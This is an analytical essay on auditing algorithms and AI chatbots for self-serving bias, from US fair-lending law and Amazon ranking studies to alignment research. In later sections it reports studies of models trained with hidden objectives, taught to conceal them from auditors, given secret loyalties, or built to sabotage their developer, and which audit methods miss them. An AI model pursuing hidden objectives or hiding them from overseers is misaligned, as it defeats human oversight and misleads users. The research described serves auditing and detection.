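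Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is still illegal if it stands in for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone can't prove disparate treatment. It declined, leaving the courts to decide what evidence is enough. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep using methods such as BISG to check their own compliance, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

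The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations sued the CFPB on May 27 in federal court in Washington. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the two sides are due to finish filing their arguments on January 12, 2027. The plaintiffs must show that the rule directly injures them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes NFHA's claim that its work on reducing disparate-impact risk will stop because lenders will no longer engage with it on the subject. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts.

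Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under ECOA and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little discussion, that ECOA allows such claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. One of the first two is the Fifth Circuit, but the Supreme Court later vacated that 1987 decision on other grounds. In February 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, urged the Fifth Circuit to hold the opposite in a case against a credit union. The court upheld judgment for the defendants on August 4, according to the Chamber's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), but a lender can win such a case without the court deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

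Other laws still allow claims against lenders based on the effects of their decisions. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and other credit secured by a home. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but disparate-impact claims under the Act rest on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, not the regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that some states, including New York and Illinois, have lending laws that allow similar claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. Maryland strengthened its fair-housing law in May. A mortgage lender can therefore still be liable for unintended effects anywhere in the country, while a credit card or car lender's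 liability may depend on the state.

### From effects to intent

Under the effects test, an auditor mainly examines the model, and needs outcome statistics for each group, evidence that the model meets a real business need, and a record of the alternatives the firm tried. Under an intent test, the auditor mainly needs documents that explain why someone chose a variable, what staff knew about its effects, and why they kept it. Outcome statistics may still help to show intent, but they are no longer enough by themselves.

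The difference matters most for learned models. If an engineer adds a neighbourhood variable to screen out Black applicants, the lender breaks the law under either test. But a model with thousands of inputs may learn a combination that tracks race without anyone intending it. Under the effects test, the lender would have to justify the resulting gap, and would lose if a fairer model worked as well. On the CFPB's reading, ECOA doesn't apply to that model unless someone meant to use the combination against a protected group. It is unclear how a court would treat a lender that discovered the combination and left it in place.

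An intent test also gives firms less reason to look for disparities, because careful testing may create evidence against them, while a firm that never tests has no record of knowing about a disparity. How far lenders will cut back on testing is uncertain. One commenter told the CFPB that banks' compliance programs would hardly change, since state officials and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, but NFHA expects lenders to lose interest in testing.

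An intent test for a self-serving factor would support only the claim that the deployer did not mean to favour itself. The firm with the outdated price for a rival's fund would pass it, although an effects test could catch the error. A chatbot that learned its bias from old sales conversations would be a similar case, because there would be no instruction or email for an auditor to find.

The two tests can also lead to opposite conclusions from the same records. Suppose a deployer's records show that it found a model that was equally useful to customers and steered them less, and that an executive rejected it because switching would cost too much. The customers would have a strong case at the third step of an effects test adapted to steering, but under an intent test the executive could reply that the firm was avoiding an expense and never wanted to steer anyone.

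## The view that outcomes measured from outside are enough

The case for judging a model only by its outcomes is that users encounter only its outputs. If those outputs do not favour the deployer, the deployer's motives and the model's inner workings do users no harm. Similarly, a customer who ends up in the worse fund loses the same amount whatever the firm's executives intended.

An auditor who measures outcomes from outside doesn't need the firm's permission, so a journalist or a rival can do it as well as a regulator. The same test works on a spreadsheet and on a language model whose weights nobody can read. It also catches accidents, such as the outdated price for a rival's fund, as long as the auditor tests the live system.

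Competition law offers a precedent for judging platforms by the effects of their conduct. Many jurisdictions have become reluctant to condemn a platform merely for selling its own goods beside other sellers' goods. According to *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024), this focus on effects has influenced how authorities handle complaints that a platform favours itself. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) likewise define a platform's ranking as biased if a different ranking could have produced a higher weighted total of benefits to customers and sellers. Under this definition, a platform can put its own product first without bias if no other ranking would raise that total. The definition is a little too lenient for a financial adviser, who must not trade off a client's benefit against a seller's at any weight.

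### Changing only the name

An outsider can run a matched-pair test by swapping the names on two products. Suppose an auditor writes descriptions of two funds, A and B, and asks a chatbot which one a customer should buy. In half the runs, A has the deployer's name and B has a rival's. In the other half, the auditor swaps the names. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the chatbot picks A when A has the deployer's name, and p₂ the share in which it picks A when B has that name. If the names make no difference, p₁ equals p₂ even if A is much better than B, because A is equally good in both halves. If p₁ is 80 percent and p₂ is 64 percent, moving the deployer's name from B to A raises A's share by 16 percentage points.

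The auditor should also vary the order of the options, since some models tend to pick whichever comes first. For this reason, *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) presented each list of brands to models in both orders.

Even a careful swap can mislead if the deployer is famous. Parikh cites earlier work in which well-known brands were chosen over others when the products had identical specifications. A famous bank's chatbot might favour the bank's name because it is well known, as any other chatbot would. An auditor can check this by adding an equally famous name whose owner has no stake in the model, or by running the test on models from other makers. A customer can also learn something true from a name, such as that the firm handles complaints well, and then some preference for it is good advice.

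All of this requires control over the inputs. Anyone can ask a chatbot about a made-up fund, but an outsider can't put Amazon's name on another company's batteries and see where they rank in Amazon's search results. Researchers who study marketplaces mostly have to compare the products already listed.

### Amazon's products in Amazon's rankings

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, on the marketplace it runs. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the US to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. The data cover 184 users, 3,019 searches and 228,281 search results. Within a given search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.16 positions higher on average than other products.

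Some of that lead could be deserved, since Amazon's brands tend to be cheap and well reviewed. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how much the Amazon brand mattered when price, ratings, delivery, availability and relevance to the search were held equal. The lead shrank to 3.84 positions. In the same regression, paid sponsorship was worth 6.55 positions, while belonging to another major brand, such as Duracell or Pampers, made no statistically detectable difference.

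Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, used Amazon's own lists as the yardstick. They collected the recommendations on the pages of 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian site. One type of list showed what other customers had viewed, and the other showed sponsored products. They then counted how many product pages recommended each item:

| Average number of pages recommending an item | Customers also viewed | Sponsored |
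|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's own backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other backpacks | 34 | 52 |

Ratings and popularity do not explain the gap for batteries. In a regression that controlled for both, along with some facts about the seller, being an Amazon battery multiplied the number of sponsored recommendations by about 15 and the number of customer-driven recommendations by 2.6.

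The comparison shows heavy promotion, but it's weaker evidence that customers were worse off. Any firm that advertises a lot will do better in the sponsored lists, and Duracell's estimated exposure rose there too, though by much less than Amazon's. The baseline is also doubtful, because Dash and colleagues assume the customer-driven lists are unbiased, yet point out that sponsored placements bring clicks and sales, which later feed into those lists.

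### Separating quality from favouritism

The deployer's product may simply be better, which is the main difficulty with judging a model from its outcomes. Controlling for quality helps only to the extent that the auditor can measure quality. In symbols:

measured lead = favouritism + g · d

Here d is how much better the deployer's products are in ways the auditor did not measure, and g is the number of positions each unit of that quality earns. Farronato and colleagues could not see how often customers clicked on or bought each product, and they accept that these rates might justify the remaining 3.84 positions. If d is negative, because customers like Amazon's brands less than the ratings suggest, the true favouritism is larger than 3.84 positions.

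Adding controls doesn't always improve an audit. A battery that Amazon has displayed prominently for years will have collected more reviews as a result. An auditor who controls for the number of reviews may count the results of past favouritism as quality.

The deployer may also control the quality scores. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) studies the Buy Box, the part of a product page that names a default seller. Amazon strikes out some reviews of sellers whose orders it fulfils. Restoring those reviews lowered such sellers' performance figures in India by nearly 20 percent. When asked to choose between competing sellers, customers preferred Amazon and its special merchants in 31 percent of cases, while Amazon's algorithm chose them in nearly 80 percent of similar cases. First-choice votes for the special merchants almost halved when customers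 saw the corrected figures.

Asking customers is a good way to avoid relying on scores that the deployer controls. It works less well when customers can't judge quality themselves, as with a pension or a medical answer.

### Identical products and sudden changes

Comparing a product with itself controls for the product's quality. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) checked whether the same item became more visible in search when Amazon was its default seller than when another firm was. They could do this because the seller in the Buy Box changes often, every 82 hours on average according to earlier research. Across 445,042 daily observations from Germany, France and the UK, they found an advantage for Amazon in only one of eight samples, French best-sellers, which were 4.9 percent more visible when Amazon sold them. If Amazon never favoured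 itself, eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would still produce at least one positive result about a third of the time.

This design removes differences between products but not between sellers, so the researchers had to control for price, shipping and seller ratings. It also can't cover Amazon Basics, which no other firm sells. For those products, Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared similar items instead, and found Amazon's products 46 to 50 percent less visible than close competitors.

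Farronato and colleagues found the opposite. The American study recorded personalised results for real shoppers, while the European one used anonymous searches and measured visibility across the whole site. Either difference could have affected the findings, as could the choice of controls. A deployer that could pick its own auditor would have little trouble finding one who would clear it using a respectable method.

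A sudden change in ranking is harder to explain by product quality. In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) tracked 100 common search terms on 22 Amazon sites from mid-2023 to March 2024, collecting 8.2 million usable listings. Amazon's products ranked 24 positions better on average than their measured characteristics would predict. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which bars it from ranking its own products more favourably than similar ones. About two months later the lead fell from around 30 positions to around 20, while other major brands stayed where they were.

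Customers are unlikely to have lost interest in Amazon's brands that quickly, so Amazon was probably responsible for at least ten of those positions. The fall also happened outside Europe, perhaps because the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month. In March 2024 Amazon said that its rankings worked "in an unbiased manner". Waldfogel's data aren't enough to determine whether that was true by then, because the remaining 20 positions could be due to favouritism, quality or both.

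Most of the fall came from a change in the set of Amazon products that appeared. A given product lost only about two positions, so an auditor who followed a fixed list of products would have missed most of the fall.

Another approach is to compare sales. If a platform ranks its own weak product third, that product should sell less than other products ranked third. This outcome-based test, which Reimers and Waldfogel compare with the regression approach, doesn't require the auditor to list everything that makes a product good. It does require sales figures, which platforms rarely share, and a way to tell how many sales the ranking caused.

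### Which company's services models put into code

Language models raise the same problem when they write software, because programs often rely on a company's service, such as speech recognition. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave 17,014 coding prompts to seven models, most of them from 2024, and identified the services in 591,083 responses.

In 15 of the task types studied, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a suitable service. Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash chose Google most often in eight of them, while most of the other models leaned toward Amazon. This alone doesn't establish that Gemini favors its maker, because Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon, and DeepSeek's model used Google for speech recognition 98.6 percent of the time, though neither company gains from sending programmers to Google. The only evidence of self-interest is how much more Gemini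 prefers Google than other makers' models do, and seven models are too few to estimate that difference well.

Popularity doesn't fully explain the choices either. Microsoft's Azure had 23 percent of the cloud market but appeared in only 2 percent of the cloud hosting code the models wrote.

The more telling result concerns code that already used a particular service. When asked to fix a bug or translate the code, the models replaced the service with a different company's in 11,582 cases, or 2 percent. In one, Gemini swapped the user's speech-recognition tool for a paid Google service. The auditor doesn't have to decide which service is best here, because the user has already chosen one. A replacement can still be an improvement, but the model should at least mention it. In a small human study, 87 percent of participants did not notice the change.

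### Whether assistants favour their own makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots are lenient toward the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

A company's scandals may be milder than its rivals', and some models are more favourable to every company. Comparing every maker's models on every company's stories cancels both differences. Suppose one company's models average 0.60 on stories about that company and 0.50 on the rest, where 1 is the most favourable score. Models from other makers average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets. The company's models score it 0.10 higher than other companies, while the baseline set by other makers' models is 0.05 lower, so the partiality of the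 company's models is 0.15.

On this scale, 1 would mean that a company's models were as favourable as possible to it and as harsh as possible to everyone else:

| Maker | Partiality | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
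| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. They held up when the researchers controlled for each model's training cutoff date, and the judging models showed no bias toward their own makers. The effects are too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation, although xAI's is about 0.6 of a point on the judges' five-point scale.

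The results are harder to interpret because models sometimes doubted whether a story was real. A keyword search flagged such doubts in 22 percent of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9 percent of their answers about other companies. A model may have better grounds to question a story about its own maker, but it could equally be making excuses. At all four companies, the newest models were the least partial. This may be real progress, or the models may recognise that they are being tested.

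Finke and Casper could not tell why the partiality exists. A company might have trained for it deliberately, or its models might have absorbed it from text written by staff. It might also have developed even though no part of the training was meant to produce it. On the outcomes view, a user need not care which explanation is right, but a company trying to remove the bias would have to find out.

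The evidence from product recommendations is more mixed. Parikh asked 102 models for a single recommendation in each of 42 categories. When asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 percent. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. A model trained to call itself Claude may give that name for reasons that have little to do with sales, but the user gets the same recommendation whatever the reason.

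An auditor has to ask models the same questions customers ask, because the wording changes the results a good deal. Nike is the usual answer when models are asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks is when they are asked to recommend one. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common answer differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

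Parikh also found a reason to test outputs even when the training data is open to inspection. In three families of open models, the shift toward the recommended brands grew during a training stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better. A search of 260,000 answer pairs used for one family found only three in which the preferred answer named the brand that models later picked.

### Promises about advertising

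OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, it promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pledged not to accept money to influence answers, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer, with a short text connecting the ad to the conversation, and that Anthropic says Claude will carry no ads.

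Language models can favour a sponsor if a deployer tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative when the deployer's instructions nudged them toward it. A short request from the user for a table was enough to stop sponsored recommendations in twelve models. These experiments show how models respond to such instructions, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or anyone else gives them.

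Outsiders have so far produced little evidence on whether OpenAI keeps its promise. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the marketing software firm SE Ranking found ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63 percent of ad placements, against 11.53 percent in Google's AI Mode. The low figure is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't establish whether the promise is kept. OpenAI uses the conversation to choose the ad, so an advertiser that suits the question may appear in both the ad and the answer even if payment had no effect on the answer. An answer can also favour an advertiser without citing it.

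A paired test would be more informative, and OpenAI would only have to sell the ads. A willing advertiser could switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks while researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions throughout. If the answers mentioned the advertiser more often in the weeks when it was paying, the promise would be false. If they did not, the researchers would have good evidence that the promise held for that advertiser and those questions.

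The researchers would have to use ChatGPT as its customers do. Testing a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, is cheaper, but the answers can draw on different sources from those that users see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 responses to shopping questions, found this difference, and also found that answers to a repeated question changed.

Switching a campaign on and off can't test the other half of the promise, that OpenAI optimises answers for what helps the user. Suppose a company trained its next model to keep people talking about subjects that attract advertisers. Paying and non-paying users would get the same altered answers whichever campaigns were running, and outside researchers would have no unaltered version of the model for comparison.

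## The view that auditors must see the weights and training data

A model can give acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a bank trains a chatbot to bring in as much revenue as possible, but doesn't yet sell a pension or earn commission on anyone else's. The chatbot's pension advice will pass any outcome test, because no answer earns the bank more than another. If the bank later launches its own pension, the chatbot may immediately start steering customers toward it. An auditor who had found the objective could have warned of this.

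Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intended, want auditors to look for the model's objective itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) compares a model with a hidden goal to a corporate spy who does good work while pursuing a secret agenda. An employer would learn very little about that agenda from the spy's performance reviews.

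On this view, an auditor who can only question the model lacks the most important evidence. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made this argument early, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for every auditor, partly because it shows how the system would really behave. It leaves open which audits need more than the minimum, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

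### Many objectives fit the same behavior

The technical name for the bank's pension problem is non-identifiability. Several objectives can explain the same behavior equally well, so an auditor can't tell from the behavior which one the model has.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure how much of this ambiguity remains after an audit. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the audited model and one from a baseline version without the training under investigation. They assume that the objective gives each answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the answer's features. The probability that the objective favours the audited model's answer over the baseline's is then

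P = σ(α · θ · Δφ)

where Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features, θ is the unknown set of weights, α is a fixed constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The auditor starts with a wide range of possible weights and uses Bayes' rule to narrow it as pairs come in. The result is a range of objectives that still fit, instead of a single best guess.

In a simplified case, the formula has only two features, the customer's benefit U and the firm's revenue F. If both answers in every pair earn the firm the same amount, the difference in F is always zero and its weight drops out of the formula, so the auditor can't learn that weight from any number of such pairs. If the difference in F always equals the difference in U, the formula depends only on the sum of the two weights. The auditor then can't distinguish an adviser that values only the customer's benefit,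 with weights of 1 and 0, from one that values only the firm's revenue, with weights of 0 and 1. Telling them apart requires questions on which the customer's interest conflicts with the firm's.

Bou and colleagues track progress by the total volume of the remaining range. This could mislead an auditor looking for steering, because the volume can shrink as other weights become better known while the weight on revenue stays as uncertain as before. The features also come from a general-purpose encoding of the text, which may not capture what an answer earns the firm.

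One test of the method used a model trained to avoid toxic language, whose true objective was known. Retraining the baseline on the inferred objective reduced its toxicity about as much as retraining it on the true one. The inferred objective was therefore useful, but a different objective that agreed with the true one on those prompts would also have passed the test.

Better questions reduce the ambiguity, but an auditor has to guess where two objectives would lead to different behavior. The training data and the model's internal activity might inform that guess.

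### A model trained to please its graders

To test whether auditors could use such clues, Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a "model organism."

Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that scores their answers by imitating human judges. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when this left users worse off. The researchers invented 52 scoring errors, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained the chatbot on AI-written articles and abstracts that reported these errors as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and left out the other five.

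The finished model also exploited the remaining five, and even new errors it had just read about in a news article during a conversation. The researchers treat this as evidence of an objective rather than a set of habits, because they define an objective by consistent behavior across many settings, including ones absent from training. They also trained the model to hide the objective when questioned.

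### Sparse autoencoders

Two of the four teams that audited the model relied on a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). As a language model reads each word, it produces long lists of numbers, and researchers have usually found these hard to interpret one number at a time. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

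Here x is the list of numbers, each d is a pattern called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature at that word. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero. One of the dictionaries Marks and colleagues used had a million features.

An SAE's features come without labels, so a researcher interprets each one by reading the training texts on which it is most active. If those texts all discuss sailing, the feature probably has to do with sailing. An auditor can therefore also use an SAE to help search the training data.

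### Four teams and one hidden objective

None of the teams knew what the model's objective was or how the researchers had planted it. To succeed, a team had to trace an odd habit of the model's to its knowledge of reward-model errors and list more than 90 percent of those errors. The decisive step was discovering that the model knew about the errors at all:

| Team | Access | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours |
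|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questions and answers only | Never (over 14) | Over 70 |

One researcher in New York found the answer for Team 1 before most of the team's members in California were awake. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the features that became active. After almost 200 of them, the researcher found one whose most typical texts were the invented articles. The organisers then split the team, and the members who hadn't seen the answer carried on as Team 2.

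Team 2 first listed the model's strange habits and studied the features that were active when they appeared. It also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. Finally, team members gave the model a list of the habits they had found, and the eighth most active feature led the team to the invented articles.

Team 3 prefilled the model's answers with the start of a private note about what it should not mention. Some of the continuations referred to reward models and to an Oxford study that the researchers had made up. Searching for those terms would have turned up the articles, but the team had found them moments earlier by searching for a fictional person's name.

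Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified less than 15 percent of the related behaviors and never found their cause. One difficulty was that, without the training data, the team couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that somebody had trained the model in each habit directly.

### Weights or data

The game is stronger evidence for the need to see the training data than for the need to see the weights. Team 3 had the weights but used the model only by sending it text and reading the replies, and it still succeeded once it could search the data. No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't show how much the weights help on their own. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are also too few for a firm comparison.

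A follow-up by Marks and colleagues further weakened the case for SAEs. They ran a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning and doesn't use the audited model. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented articles came 20th. But SAEs did succeed in some places where the search failed. For instance, two features related to the reward-model errors were active on more than 90 percent of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. This is better evidence that the weights can reveal something the data search misses, though the researchers thought of looking there only after noticing one of those features.

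Real training data would probably help an auditor less, because the invented articles stated the secret plainly, even though they made up only one in 10,000 documents. A firm's old sales conversations wouldn't contain an article explaining that the chatbot should favour the firm's funds. Parikh had the same problem when searching training data for the source of a brand preference.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The objective was harder to elicit from their replica. Asking the original model to continue a third-person description of the assistant had exposed key information in 11.4 percent of attempts, but the same method almost never worked on the replica. One SAE feature did become active when the replica exploited the scoring errors, even though the SAE was trained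 on the unaltered Llama. But that feature was also active on chemistry and technology texts, so an auditor could easily have dismissed it. The researchers didn't test this with a blind game.

Comparing a model with an earlier version can also expose a planted objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words whose probabilities shift after further training. In a model with the reward-model objective, it found "chocolate", "poetry" and the programming language Kotlin, all of which appear in the list of scoring errors. A deployer that adapts a vendor's model may be able to supply both versions, and an auditor could reasonably ask for them.

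Planted advertising is closer to a self-serving factor. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained two open models to promote a fictional dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse, and two unrelated causes. They found internal features that were 5 to 22 times as active on the biased answers as on comparison answers. Suppressing these features eliminated the planted behaviors, and the comparison answers remained free of them. But the researchers built their SAEs from conversations in which the bias already showed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method can trace and remove a known bias than that it can find an unknown one.

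### AuditBench

Human auditing games are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviors. One subtly promotes itself when summarising information, another has a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

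The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted up to ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers gave the agent different tools and ran it 16 times on each model with each one. Some of the results were:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
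| Chat, plus user messages written by the audited model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a large and varied set of prompts written by a helper model. Without that help, they did no better than chat alone.

None of the three requires the weights, which counts against the view that auditors must look inside the model. White-box tools such as SAEs raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the strongest concealment training. Still, the best tools require more access than an ordinary customer has. For example, a customer using a bank's app can't write the start of the chatbot's answer.

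Tools that uncovered useful evidence often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, an SAE listed features about the format of programming contests, which suggested that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence, so the low scores partly reflect the agent's limitations.

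The way the researchers planted a behavior affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it, and others from example conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to the behavior, using a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, and 22.2 percent of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. A chatbot that picks up a bias from a firm's sales conversations has learned from demonstrations, which is the harder case for an auditor.

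Chatting with the model easily exposed behaviors that show up in most conversations, such as self-promotion. Sheshadri and colleagues report that chat often failed to bring out the secret loyalty and the favoritism toward Anthropic staff, which depend on context. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar weakness. But on models with the weaker concealment training, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it had the audited model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition that triggers the favoritism. No white-box tool helped find the favoritism.

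Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The agent also gets ten guesses per attempt, which makes success easier than it would be for an auditor who has to name one fault and defend the finding.

### Automated audits in practice

Anthropic uses auditing agents on its own models. Its July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents. One runs open-ended investigations, one builds tests for a given behavior, and one holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. According to the announcement of the agents, the third found seven of ten planted behaviors.

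*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of whether Anthropic's audits could catch a model working against the company. A human auditor had to tell three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones. An agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and the auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

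The agent's summaries and average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. The agent had correctly flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but those conversations did not stand out in the averages because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. An audit for steering could fail in the same way if it reported only an average over thousands of conversations. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result covers only the easy version of the task.

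A method from April 2026 gives a better reason to want the weights, because it works only for someone who can modify the model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained many copies of a model, each with a different known behavior. They then trained one small add-on that makes all the copies describe what they have learned. An auditor can attach the add-on to another model built on the same base and ask that model what it has learned. The method achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark.

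### Which audits gain from inside access

Companies resist sharing weights and internal activity because this could expose trade secrets and personal data. This conflict has led to interest in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what access to weights and internal activity adds to three kinds of audit.

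The first was a fairness audit, which estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Inside access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power. This is expected, because the averages can be calculated from the outputs. The average amount of steering in a set of recommendations is a similar quantity, so an auditor can probably measure it without inside access.

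Inside access mattered more for catching a developer that cheats by reporting the model's response to a different question. The researchers scored their detectors by the probability that a detector rates a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, detectors scored 0.5 regardless of the number of questions. Full access raised the score by about 0.19 on average. The models tested were small classifiers with five inputs, but a deployer that showed auditors cleaner answers than its customers get would pose a related problem.

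The third audit tested for lies by large language models. A detector given one layer of internal activity scored 0.92 after training on 100 conversations, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored after training on 3,000 conversations without internal activity. Adding deeper layers improved the score very little on most models. For this task, a regulator could therefore get much of the benefit without demanding full access.

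But the best lie detectors did well only on the type of lie they were trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on others. On one type they did no better than guessing. More data often made the results on new types slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors had become too specialised.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Finding a planted flaw shows auditors that their method can find a flaw of that kind, but not how often it would miss one that arose naturally or that someone had hidden better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors will also help with natural ones.

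The miss rate determines how informative a clean audit is. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective that favours its deployer, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit catches 58 percent of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent. If it catches 22 percent, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. If it catches 5 percent of natural objectives, the chance is still about 9.5 percent.

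Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, give good reason to doubt that the rates carry over. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but white-box tools still found it far more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often hardest to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training data instead of adding it in a separate stage at the end, and a natural bias would be more likely to arise during normal training.

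The researchers also trained new models on the answers of models with the quirks, which passed the quirks on. One tool identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models and 16.3 percent in the new ones. The SEC was therefore right to ask about data generated by another model, since a bias inherited this way may be especially hard to detect by examining the model's internals. The tools worked best when the auditor had a version of the model without the quirk, which auditors of leading commercial models often lack.

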